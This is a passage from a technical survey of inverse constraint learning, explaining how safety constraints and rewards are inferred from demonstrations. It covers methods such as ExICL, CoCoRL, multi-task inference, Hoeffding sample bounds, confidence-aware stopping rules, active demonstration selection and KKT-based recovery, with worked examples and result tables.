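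An observer who didn't know about the limit would conclude that the better action is worth about 1.1 more than the other, since that difference produces 75 percent without any constraint. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. It could be 2 or 200, because a stronger preference doesn't change behaviour once the limit binds. An observer who knows neither the reward nor the limit can't tell from the recordings whether there is a constraint at all.

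Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in their setting, an inferred reward is reliable under all nearby dynamics and all possible limits only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. Demonstrations alone don't identify the reward this precisely. They can if researchers first restrict the reward to combinations of chosen features that can reproduce neither the safety cost nor bonuses that cancel out along a trajectory.

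### Choosing from the feasible set

An engineer doesn't always have to choose between the constraints that fit the five trips. They all forbid A and permit B, even though they differ on C. Chou and colleagues use this kind of agreement in a method that can recover a guaranteed underapproximation of the constraint, meaning that everything it marks as unsafe is unsafe, provided its assumptions hold. The guarantee doesn't cover what the method leaves unmarked, so a robot that treated the unmarked region as safe could take C even though C may be forbidden.

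The smallest constraint leaves C open too. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, raise several objections to choosing it. Finding the smallest constraint is intractable when states are continuous, and the sparsity penalty that usually replaces the search is very sensitive to its weight. Even if an algorithm found the smallest constraint, the demonstrator may have been following a bigger one. This last objection seems decisive to me, since real rules usually apply well beyond one person's errands. A rule against walking on railway land covers miles of track, but the smallest constraint that fits the neighbour's walk to the station covers only the yard that would have saved her time.

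The Bayesian method from the last section keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability, called the posterior. The result depends on the prior, which is each constraint's probability before anyone sees the demonstrations. Equal priors and five trips at $\beta=1$ gave an 83 percent probability that C is forbidden. If the engineer instead starts with a 5 percent probability that a route like C is forbidden, the same trips raise it to only 20 percent. With a perfect optimiser, the posterior equals the prior.

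The posterior is still useful because the robot can use it to decide about C without knowing whether C is safe. Suppose an accident carries a penalty of 100 and C would save the robot 5. C isn't worth it if the chance of an accident is 20 percent, because the expected penalty is 20, but it is worth it at 1 percent, where the expected penalty is only 1.

Another option is to choose the policy that does best on average across the rewards that fit the demonstrations, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They prefer this to acting on an arbitrary one of those rewards in a new environment, which is often too optimistic, or guarding against the worst one, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Because expected reward is linear in the reward function, the policy that does best on average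 is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid, and they derive a formula for the centroid.

The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, which seems neutral, makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before anyone has seen a demonstration. Roughly, a turning that leads to a junction with three exits will be the right choice more often than one with a single exit, because the best of three random rewards tends to be higher than one random reward. They correct the weights so that all policies start out equally likely to be optimal.

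Averaging the candidates' costs fails for hard constraints because it forbids everything that any candidate forbids. If half of the candidates give C a cost of 1 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.5, which exceeds a limit of zero and so rules out C just as a cost of 1 would.

### Keeping a varied set of candidates

Zhao and colleagues propose giving the practitioner several constraints that fit the demonstrations and letting her choose among them using what she knows about the application. But earlier methods train a policy under a candidate constraint to check whether it reproduces the demonstrations, and training one for every candidate would take far too long.

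Their algorithm, ExICL, replaces the training with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. Zhao and colleagues train the model once, on recorded trajectories from the demonstrator and from other agents whose behaviour need not have been safe. To check a candidate, ExICL generates a trajectory and at each step nudges it towards higher reward and lower cost under that candidate. In effect it samples trajectories with probability proportional to

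$$p(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)-\lambda c(\tau)}$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how typical the trajectory is of the recordings, $r(\tau)$ and $c(\tau)$ are its total reward and cost, and $\lambda$ is the price on cost. If the result matches a demonstration, the candidate joins the set. Otherwise the algorithm raises the cost of the generated trajectory, lowers the cost of the demonstrated ones and tries again. The constraint network has to judge half-finished trajectories as well, so its training data include noisy copies.

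Once a candidate has passed, ExICL searches for a different one by adding a term to the objective. This term favours permissive constraints and pushes the new network's outputs away from those of the constraints already found. Repeating the search with several weights on the term gives constraints of varying sparsity. In the three-route example, "A is forbidden" and "A and C are forbidden" would both lead to B, so both could enter the set.

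Zhao and colleagues compared ExICL with several methods, including the offline method of Quan and colleagues, on three mazes and three simulated robots. The robots had to avoid moving backwards, keep below a speed limit, or limit how fast their legs turned. The rewards in this comparison count only what the agent earned before it first violated a constraint.

| Task | Reward, ExICL | Reward, Quan and colleagues | Cost, ExICL | Cost, Quan and colleagues |
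|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Maze with two walls | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| L-shaped maze | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Running robot, no moving backwards | 5298 | 2315 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Walking robot, speed limit | 1862 | 1587 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four-legged robot, leg speed | 3061 | 3073 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These results are good, but they are for single constraints. In the mazes, Zhao and colleagues used the constraints found at the strongest sparsity setting to make the comparison with earlier methods fair. The table therefore supports the diffusion check more than it supports the idea of keeping a set of constraints.

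To assess variety, the ExICL paper compares the method with two simple ways of getting different constraints, adding noise to a learned network and restarting the training from random values. ExICL's constraints disagreed more about the cost of rule-breaking trajectories, while the cost of the demonstrator's own trajectories stayed low throughout. But when the limit is close to zero, costs of 5 and 50 both forbid a trajectory, so some of the disagreement may only reflect the arbitrary scale of the cost. A practitioner needs constraints that disagree about whether C is open.

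In the robot tests, under different constraints from the set, the running robot covered different distances, the walking robot lifted its foot higher, and the four-legged robot headed north. So at least some of the candidates led to different behaviour, although the demonstrations can't determine which of them is right.

### When the reward is unknown too

If we don't know the reward, we have no particular reason to suspect A. The feasible set then consists of reward-constraint pairs, and in many of them the constraint forbids nothing. We still know that the demonstrator was safe, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* introduces a method, CoCoRL, that relies only on that fact.

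CoCoRL permits exactly the mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. Suppose the true rule allows A on at most 10 percent of trips. One demonstrator takes A on 10 percent of her trips and B on the rest, and another, on a different errand, always takes C. A robot that copies each of them half of the time takes A on 5 percent of its trips, which is within the limit. This works for any mixture and any number of constraints, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks, because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of the expected costs of its parts, and an average of numbers within a limit is also within it.

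To make this practical, CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as visits to a state or time spent off the road. It assumes that costs are weighted sums of these features. The mixtures form a convex shape with the demonstrations at its corners, and each flat side corresponds to a linear inequality that gives an inferred cost function and its limit. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm can optimise a new reward inside the shape. When the totals are estimated from recordings, the guarantee holds up to a small error with high probability.

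However, CoCoRL excludes a great deal of safe behaviour. A robot that takes A on 10 percent of its trips and C on the other 90 percent obeys the true rule, but no mixture of the two demonstrators behaves like this. The exclusion is justified given the information CoCoRL has. Suppose C also had a cost of 0.1, A had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1. Both demonstrators would still be exactly at the limit, but the robot's expected cost would be 0.19. The paper proves that for any policy outside the mixtures, there are rewards and constraints under which the demonstrators are optimal and the policy is unsafe. Permitting more behaviour therefore requires further information.

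The natural alternative is to pool the demonstrations and infer a shared penalty with inverse reinforcement learning, but this can be impossible even when the rewards are known. For example, two demonstrators might both use A on one trip in ten and B otherwise, with A worth 1 more than B to the first and 3 more to the second. Someone keeps mixing A and B under a penalty only if it makes the two equally attractive, so the penalty on A must be exactly 1 for the first demonstrator and exactly 3 for the second. No shared penalty fits both, although the rule "A on at most one trip in ten" does. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method by giving the shared constraint a different weight in each task.

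In experiments on 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain squares, CoCoRL's policies were always safe, and their rewards approached the best a safe policy could earn as demonstrations accumulated. Three versions of pooled reward inference all produced unsafe policies, even the one that was given the true rewards. In a driving simulator, policies from reward inference mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. CoCoRL's policies drove safely, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy in the inferred safe set, the car stood still before the intersection.

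The same grid experiments give some support to Kim and colleagues' objection that CoCoRL generalises poorly. As long as the dynamics stayed the same, a baseline that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new reward did exactly as well as CoCoRL. This was guaranteed because a linear reward reaches its maximum over a convex shape at a corner, and the corners are demonstrations.

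Coarser features loosen this restriction. In the driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns, then did much better than the stored policies at going straight ahead. Nobody had demonstrated going straight, but it can have the same totals for speed, distance and crashes as a mixture of turns. With coarser features, however, the guarantee may miss some dangers, because the method can't detect a danger that none of the features measures.

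### Splitting the reward into a task and a constraint

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) assume that the task reward is partly known. An engineer lists the features it may depend on, such as the distance to the goal, but doesn't have to write the reward itself.

Their method first infers one overall reward that accounts for the demonstrations. It then looks for the task reward, built only from the listed features, whose policy comes closest to the overall policy. Whatever is left over becomes the constraint:

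$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)-c(s,a)$$

In a new setting, the engineer supplies a new task reward and keeps $c$. The limit on $c$ at each step is its highest value in the demonstrations, so that all demonstrated behaviour stays permissible.

Jang and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional physics simulator, with 32 demonstrations for each task. In tray-carrying, a tray had to move an object to a goal without tilting it more than 15 degrees. In wall-following, an agent had to reach a goal while staying within a narrow range of distances from a wall. In wiping, a bar had to maintain pressure on a curved surface. The tests used new objects, new start and goal positions, and 100 randomly generated curves each for the wall and the surface.

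Jang and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate in all the new environments. On the tray task it succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of trials, and with new objects its success rate was up to 72 percent higher than that of the next best method, the alternating loop that Malik, Anwar and colleagues published in 2021. When positions were similar to those in the demonstrations, Malik and colleagues' method did about as well as the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues, but both did much worse when the object changed. Jang and colleagues think the other methods' constraints still contained parts of the old task. A separate test on 100 reaching problems supports this. The other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with the true task reward, while Jang and colleagues' constraint was almost uncorrelated with it.

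The researchers also ran the tray and wall tasks on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. It also moved a ball along a new curved wall using a constraint learned in simulation. The demonstrators in these tests were programs trained under constraints the researchers had written, so they were more consistent than people often are.

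The split between preferences and constraints depends on which features the engineer lists. If the neighbour takes the high street because she likes the bakery, but the engineer has listed only walking time, the method will treat her preference as part of the constraint. A delivery robot given that constraint would then avoid safe streets because they have no bakery.

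## Deciding how many tasks and demonstrations to collect

The neighbour in the earlier example walks to the station along the high street (B), never through the goods yard (A) or along the canal towpath (C). If she reliably picks the best permitted route, a hundred more walks to the station would not help show whether the towpath is forbidden. A visit to a friend who lives by the canal is informative whichever way she goes, because the towpath is the best route there. She takes the towpath, and under a hard constraint that single trip shows that it is permitted. A longer route would have suggested that it was forbidden.

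Repeated demonstrations can even mislead an observer who thinks the demonstrator's choices are noisier than they are. If she makes a hundred trips without using the towpath, he will be almost certain that it is closed, even though she is just consistent in choosing her route.

The tasks should also take demonstrators to different parts of the environment. Shah and colleagues simulated two kinds of demonstrator on a 6-by-6 grid, one that preferred walking on grass and one that preferred rocks, and recorded ten trajectories from each. Their algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither kind of demonstrator had visited, including one near the top right corner. All the demonstrators walked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so their different preferences changed the routes a little but gave them no reason to visit the rest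 of the grid.

### One policy for each task, one constraint for all of them

Kim and colleagues infer a constraint from several tasks at once. Each task has its own known reward and its own demonstrations, while the dynamics and the safety constraint are the same throughout. They set up the search as a game. On one side is a policy for each task, trained to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. On the other side is the constraint, which the algorithm chooses so that it penalises those policies more than it penalises the demonstrators:

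$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi^{\text{demo}}_k,c)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $J(\pi_k,c)$ is the expected total cost of the policy trained for task $k$, and $J(\pi^{\text{demo}}_k,c)$ is the demonstrator's expected total cost on the same task. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Discard every candidate constraint under which some demonstrator's total cost would be above zero.
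2. Train one policy per task under the current constraint, with a cost limit of zero.
3. Choose the remaining candidate with the largest total gap in the formula, averaged over all rounds so far. A regularising term keeps the choice from swinging wildly between rounds.
4. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the constraint that did best on validation data.

The three routes illustrate the effect of the sum. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 on the first errand and 3, 1 and 2 on the second, so the demonstrator takes B and then C. A is already closed, and the trained policies keep some randomness, with $\beta=1$. The table shows how much more often each policy uses each route than the demonstrator does.

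| | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| First errand | 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 | 0.27 − 0 = +0.27 |
| Second errand | 0.27 − 0 = +0.27 | 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 |

With only the first errand, the algorithm could widen the gap by assigning a cost to C, and would end up forbidding it. With both errands, assigning a cost to C doesn't widen the gap. Step 1 has also discarded every constraint that assigns a cost to C, since the second demonstrator uses it. Kim and colleagues attribute over-conservative constraints to this randomness, which takes a policy to places the demonstrator didn't visit.

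They also prove that, for a single task, after enough rounds at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe under the true constraint. This holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal. But the guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations, so a constraint can satisfy it and still needlessly put half the town off limits.

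### Ten goals in a maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task version on a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, in a maze whose walls it could walk through. Every step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The reward depended only on how close the robot was to its goal, so a robot that ignored the cost would walk straight through the walls. There were ten tasks, one for each cell in the rightmost column of a 10-by-10 grid, and each task had two starting positions on the left. The demonstrators were programs that knew where the walls were, and the learner had to infer the walls' positions from ten sets of demonstrations.

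The researchers compared four ways of using the data. One fitted a constraint to a single task. Two others fitted ten separate constraints and then took either their average or their maximum in each cell. The fourth was the joint fit. To draw each result as a map, they averaged the learned cost over 100,000 points in every cell and marked the cell as wall if the average passed 0.5. Of the 100 cells, 36 were really wall and 64 were open. Counting cells in the published maps gives the following:

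| Method | Real wall cells found (of 36) | Open cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten separate fits | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| Maximum of ten separate fits | 36 | 33 | 10 |
| Joint fit to ten tasks | 36 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods found every real wall, so the extra tasks helped only by removing false walls. A robot that obeyed the constraint learned from a single task would have been safe but unable to reach seven of its ten goals.

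Averaging didn't help, even though it used the same ten sets of demonstrations as the joint fit. If only one demonstrator enters a cell, that task's fit leaves the cell open, but the other nine fits have no evidence that it is safe, and the average follows the majority. The maximum is worse because a false wall in any one of the ten fits is enough to close a cell. The minimum would make more sense for a hard constraint, since one safe visit shows that a cell is allowed. But if one fit missed a real wall because crossing it offered no advantage in that task, the minimum would open that wall for every task. In the joint fit, a task with no evidence about a cell doesn't affect whether that cell is closed.

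### What exact recovery would take

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint completely, apart from its scale. A demonstrator who is exactly at the limit supplies one equation about the unknown costs. In their formulation costs can be negative and the limit is zero, so the rule "A on at most one trip in ten" becomes a cost of 0.9 for A and −0.1 for each of B and C. Suppose one demonstrator splits her trips 10, 60 and 30 percent between A, B and C, and another splits hers 10, 30 and 60 percent. Both are at the limit, which gives

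$$0.1a+0.6b+0.3c=0,\qquad 0.1a+0.3b+0.6c=0.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $b=c$, and then $a=-9b$. The two demonstrators have fixed the ratios between all three costs.

In general, every state-action pair has an unknown cost, and the lemma requires as many demonstrator policies as there are pairs. (Two were enough for three routes because the shares have to add up to 1.) Each policy must be optimal for its own reward, be limited by the constraint, and use every available action at least occasionally. No policy may be a mixture of the others, because a mixture only repeats equations the observer already has. A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each would need 400 such policies. The authors call these assumptions "quite strong" and exact recovery a "red herring on realistic problems".

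Even 400 demonstrators would leave some ambiguity if they all acted in the same environment. Suppose there is a penalty for entering a certain square and an equal reward for leaving it. The two cancel for anyone who passes through, so no number of demonstrations through that square can reveal whether the penalty exists. This is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same, but if they change, a robot may enter the square and leave by a move that doesn't earn the reward.

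### What good average behaviour would take

A robot needs a constraint that works on the tasks it will actually get, not the cost of every action everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore also ask how many demonstrated tasks are enough for good behaviour on average, assuming the demonstrated and later tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Each candidate constraint has a score on each task, which is the trained policy's total cost minus the demonstrator's. With a limited number of tasks, the algorithm can only estimate a candidate's average score. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent values is far from the true mean, provided that the values stay within a known range. If a trip has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, a score lies between $-T$ and $T$, a range of width $2T$. With $N$ candidates and $K$ tasks, the probability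 that any of the estimates is off by more than $\Delta$ is at most

$$2N\exp\!\left(-\frac{2K\Delta^2}{(2T)^2}\right).$$

Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $K$ gives the number of tasks. For trips of 10 steps, 1,000 candidates, a failure probability of 5 percent and an error of 1, the result is

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{(2T)^2}{2\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\;=\;\frac{20^2}{2}\,\ln\frac{2000}{0.05}\;=\;200\times 10.597\;\approx\;2{,}120.$$

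The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 candidates instead of 1,000 | 3,501 |
| Failure probability of 1 percent instead of 5 | 2,442 |
| Error of 0.5 instead of 1 | 8,478 |
| Trips of 20 steps instead of 10 | 8,478 |

The required number of tasks depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousand times as many candidates needs about 65 percent more tasks. In theory, this keeps the number of tasks manageable for flexible constraints. Greater precision and longer trips require many more tasks. The paper actually allows costs between −1 and 1, which doubles the width of the range, so the original example would also need 8,478 tasks.

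These numbers make the result look better than it is, because an accurate score doesn't guarantee a safe robot. In the paper's main theorem, an estimation error of $\Delta$ adds up to $3\Delta T$ to the average excess cost, on top of a term that shrinks as training continues. With $\Delta=1$ and $T=10$, that is 30, but a ten-step trip can't cost more than 10, so the 2,120 tasks would guarantee nothing about safety. Reducing $3\Delta T$ to 1 would take an error of one thirtieth and, by the formula that gave 2,120, about 1.9 million tasks. A tighter proof would surely need far fewer, but 2,120 should not be taken as a recommended number of tasks.

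The bound is also on the number of tasks, not the number of trips recorded for each. Kim and colleagues say they ignore the errors that come from having few recordings of each task, so the calculation assumes that the observer already knows each demonstrator's expected cost. The guarantee applies to the average over tasks. Suppose the towpath is the best route on only one errand in 500. Ten random errands would have a 2 percent chance of including such a case, and 2,120 errands would have a nearly 99 percent chance. Until one appears, the observer can't tell whether the towpath is open, and a mistake about it would barely change the average.

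### Why ten tasks were enough for the maze

The maze needed only ten tasks while the bound requires thousands, but these numbers don't conflict, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any set of candidates and any distribution of tasks, including very difficult ones. The maze was easy because its walls formed two solid blocks and the constraint network took only the robot's position as input, so evidence about one point carried over to its neighbours. Kim and colleagues also put a goal in every cell of the far column instead of drawing goals at random, and the ten routes together probably crossed most of the open floor.

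The researchers then measured the learned policies on the same ten tasks. They didn't test an eleventh goal, though the map in the last row of the table suggests that one would have been easy. In a maze with a side room that none of the ten routes entered, the inferred constraints could still have included a false wall across the room's door, however many times the robot repeated those routes.

A single task is enough when the constraint is simple enough. In another experiment, the same ant had to keep its speed below 0.75, and the algorithm only had to find that one number. After ten rounds of training on one task, its estimate was off by 0.006. With noise added to the demonstrator's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe.

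In related work on learning rewards, *Generalize and Guide* (2026) also found that extra tasks soon stop helping. Going from two tasks to four improved a simulated robot's success at stacking blocks, but more variety made almost no difference on a lever-pulling task. The paper concludes that performance levels off once the tasks reach some minimum diversity, but gives no way to know that minimum in advance. The minimum evidently depends on the task.

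Collecting more tasks won't recover the true rule if the set of candidate constraints doesn't include it. For example, a cost function that scores one state and action at a time can't express "wipe the table before you put the plates down", because neither action is wrong in itself. *ILCL* (2025) addresses learning temporal constraints of this kind and compares its method with Kim and colleagues' in simulated navigation, wiping and peg-insertion tasks.

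The maze example suggests starting data collection with a list of places the robot might go in future tasks. Each place needs at least one demonstration task for which a sensible demonstrator would go there if it were allowed. Even two hundred tasks may miss some of these places, although ten may be enough to cover them all.

### Knowing when to stop

A robot that stops collecting demonstrations when new ones no longer change anything may stop too early. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which lets a robot decide when it has seen enough to learn a reward, includes two simple rules of this kind as baselines. Under the first, the robot stops once its best policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the second, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops once its policy predicts every action in them.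 The neighbour's walks to the station would satisfy both rules within a week but leave the towpath undecided. The second rule would be much less likely to stop too early if the robot set aside whole errands instead of single trips.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check whether there are enough demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 80 percent, and a target reward. The method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, this constraint has to be very strict, so a policy that obeys it earns little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. If the policy reaches the target reward, there are enough demonstrations. If not, the user collects more and runs the procedure again.

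The calculation uses a beta distribution to describe uncertainty about the proportion of people who would judge a trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and adds up fractional counts for and against its being safe. The method then takes a low quantile of the resulting distribution instead of its mean. At 80 percent confidence, the true proportion has an 80 percent probability of exceeding this quantile.

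If all the counts are in favour, the cautious estimate is 0.45 for a count of 1, 0.76 for a count of 5 and 0.93 for a count of 20. A trajectory that resembles no demonstration has a count of zero and an estimate of 0.20, so it remains practically ruled out. Raising the confidence level to 95 percent lowers the estimate for a count of 5 to 0.61.

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and on two highway-driving tasks based on recordings of human drivers. On four of the five robots, fewer than 30 percent of trajectories broke the true constraint at 70 percent confidence. The exception was Biased Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns more reward by moving towards the forbidden side. Earlier methods had also failed on this task.

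To test the stopping rule, they gave a two-legged walking robot 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80 percent confidence. Violations eventually fell below 20 percent in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. When they raised the reward target from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, the method needed more demonstrations. With the number fixed at 150, they then varied the confidence from 30 to 90 percent. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward, so someone who can't collect more data can still reach a reward target by accepting more risk.

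Having 80 percent confidence that an inferred constraint is strict enough doesn't mean that a policy will break the true rule less than 20 percent of the time, although the experiments treat the two as the same. If the constraint wrongly allows one high-reward shortcut, a policy may take it on every trip, even if the constraint had an 80 percent chance of being right. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a policy without violations.

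A second difficulty is that the method adds up evidence from every demonstration as if each were new, including the hundred trips along B. Suppose the network computed a slight similarity between the towpath and the high street, and each high-street trip added 0.05 to the towpath's count. Five trips would give the towpath an estimate of 0.28, and a hundred would raise it to 0.76, although the neighbour had still never been there. The experiments varied the number of demonstrations but not the variety of tasks, so the results don't show how often this happens. Comparing against every demonstration is also slow. Training took about 80 hours on average for the simulated robots and 95 for the driving tasks.

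### Choosing the next demonstration

A stopping rule can show that the data are insufficient without showing which demonstration to collect next. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the demonstrator's path will follow the part of the constraint boundary that is most uncertain.

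Their algorithm first looks for points where existing demonstrations touched the boundary of the unknown constraint. A demonstrator who wants a short, smooth path has no reason to bend it in open space, so a bend that the known dynamics and constraints can't explain marks a point on the boundary. The algorithm then fits a Gaussian process to these points. This statistical model estimates the constraint at every location and how uncertain each estimate is, with uncertainty growing with distance from the data.

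The learner samples several complete constraints from the fitted model, all consistent with the demonstrations. It finds the most uncertain point on each constraint's boundary, then looks for a start and a goal on either side of that point so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the obstacle there. The start and goal should lie along a line that runs past the bulge if the obstacle bulges outwards at that point, or along a line at right angles to the surface if it curves inwards. Since the shape is unknown, the learner requests demonstrations for both cases, adds them to the data and refits the model.

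Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points that each method wrongly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system and obstacle | Errors, chosen starts and goals | Errors, random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
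| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |
| Point mass in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

Choosing the demonstrations instead of selecting them at random cut the errors by a factor of seven or more for the quadcopter and all three unicycle obstacles, but by less than a quarter for the rectangle. The random method's errors were mostly near the obstacles' edges, where a robot taking the shortest path will go. The researchers also report better results on a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and on real hardware, but they show these only in pictures because the space of joint positions is too large to sample well.

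The method assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and what the demonstrator is minimising, and that every demonstration is at least locally optimal. Zhang and colleagues relax the first assumption by learning the dynamics from the demonstrations. The proposed starts and goals may also be unsafe. In most of the searches, the learner accepts a start or goal if it estimates at least a 55 percent chance that it is safe, and in one search it accepts 30 percent for the start. Outside a simulator, the demonstrator has to be free to refuse them.

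Yue and colleagues choose individual states to visit instead of whole demonstrations. One version of their algorithm visits the states where its estimate of the cost is least certain. The other explores only with policies that could still be optimal, so it doesn't sample states that no sensible policy would enter. It needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies they compared. For both versions, the bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to one over the square of the permitted error. Someone must be available to show what the demonstrator would do in every state, and the learner may enter forbidden states while exploring.

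A collector can also vary the environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards, where tolls and refunds that cancel out cause the same ambiguity as they do for constraints. Researchers can often change an object's friction or weight easily, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, because there is too little data to tell which are informative. It then picks the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's noise level is known. Nobody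 has yet shown the same reduction for constraints.

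## Getting more evidence from each demonstration

A demonstrator who walks up to a boundary reveals more about it than one who stays well clear. If going further would have earned her more reward, the boundary is probably where she stopped. Researchers in inverse optimal control express this reasoning as equations, which can locate a constraint from a single demonstration under the right assumptions.

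### A boundary at 4 metres

Suppose a demonstrator walks along a corridor and earns 2 for every metre, so her reward at position $x$ is $r(x)=2x$. She stops at $x=4$. An observer assumes there is some limit $x\le b$ and wants to find $b$.

At the best permitted position, the reward pulls her forward and the limit pushes back just as hard. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, express this balance:

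$$x\le b,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,(x-b)=0,\qquad r'(x)=\lambda$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the strength of the push. The first condition keeps her within the limit, and the second means that the limit can only hold her back. The third means that a limit she isn't touching doesn't push at all. The fourth means that the push equals the pull, $r'(x)$, which is the reward for one more metre. That reward is 2, so $\lambda=2$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the third condition gives $b=4$. Without the reward, her position would have shown only that $b$ is at least 4.

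Now suppose she stopped because walking tires her instead. Her real reward is $8x-x^2$, which peaks at 4 metres. The pull there is $8-2\cdot 4=0$, so $\lambda=0$ and $b$ could be anything from 4 upwards. An observer who wrongly uses $2x$ still gets $b=4$, and his equations balance, so the fit doesn't reveal his mistake. If the real limit is at 10 metres, his robot will avoid six metres of safe corridor.

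A second limit can cause the same mistake. If she is carrying a lamp on a 4-metre cable, the cable alone may be what stops her. An observer who includes the cable as a known constraint learns only that $b$ is at least 4, while one who omits it puts the boundary at 4. Dynamics can also restrict a demonstrator's motion, so the KKT conditions for a whole trajectory treat each step of the dynamics as a constraint with its own multiplier. Qiu and colleagues use these conditions to find bends in a trajectory that only an unknown obstacle can explain.

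### From better trajectories to optimality conditions

Chou and colleagues (2018) looked for trajectories that would have beaten the demonstration. Their algorithm starts from one such trajectory and repeatedly moves a random distance in a random direction, staying among trajectories that the dynamics allow and that still beat the demonstration. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that blocks every better trajectory but not the demonstration. The method needs a near-optimal demonstrator, and sampling becomes difficult when the dynamics are complicated.

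*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) replaces the sampling with a program that searches for a constraint under which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions. The demonstrations only have to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it. A path round the left side of a pond can be locally optimal even if the right side is shorter.

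This weaker assumption yields less information. In one of the paper's examples, two paths bend around a box-shaped obstacle. If both are the best paths overall, something must block every shorter one, which shows that part of the box is unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, a wall with no thickness that just touches them would explain both bends, so the method marks nothing as unsafe. In the corridor, the observer avoided this problem by assuming that everything beyond $b$ is forbidden. Without that assumption, the conditions show only that something stops her at 4, and 5 could be safe.

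The same program can classify a single state. It searches for a constraint that fits all the demonstrations and makes the state safe. If none exists, the state must be unsafe. Likewise, the state must be safe if no constraint that fits the demonstrations makes it unsafe. If both kinds of constraint exist, the state remains undecided. The classifications are guaranteed to be correct if the true constraint has the assumed form and the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal.

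Chou, Ozay and Berenson tested this on a simulated robot bartender with a seven-joint arm. Five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, were enough to recover 15 unknown numbers describing the bar, the cabinet, the permitted tilt of the drink and the customer's personal space. The calculation took 17 seconds and identified all the safe and unsafe regions, even though the demonstrations weren't quite optimal. A sampling method didn't learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits.

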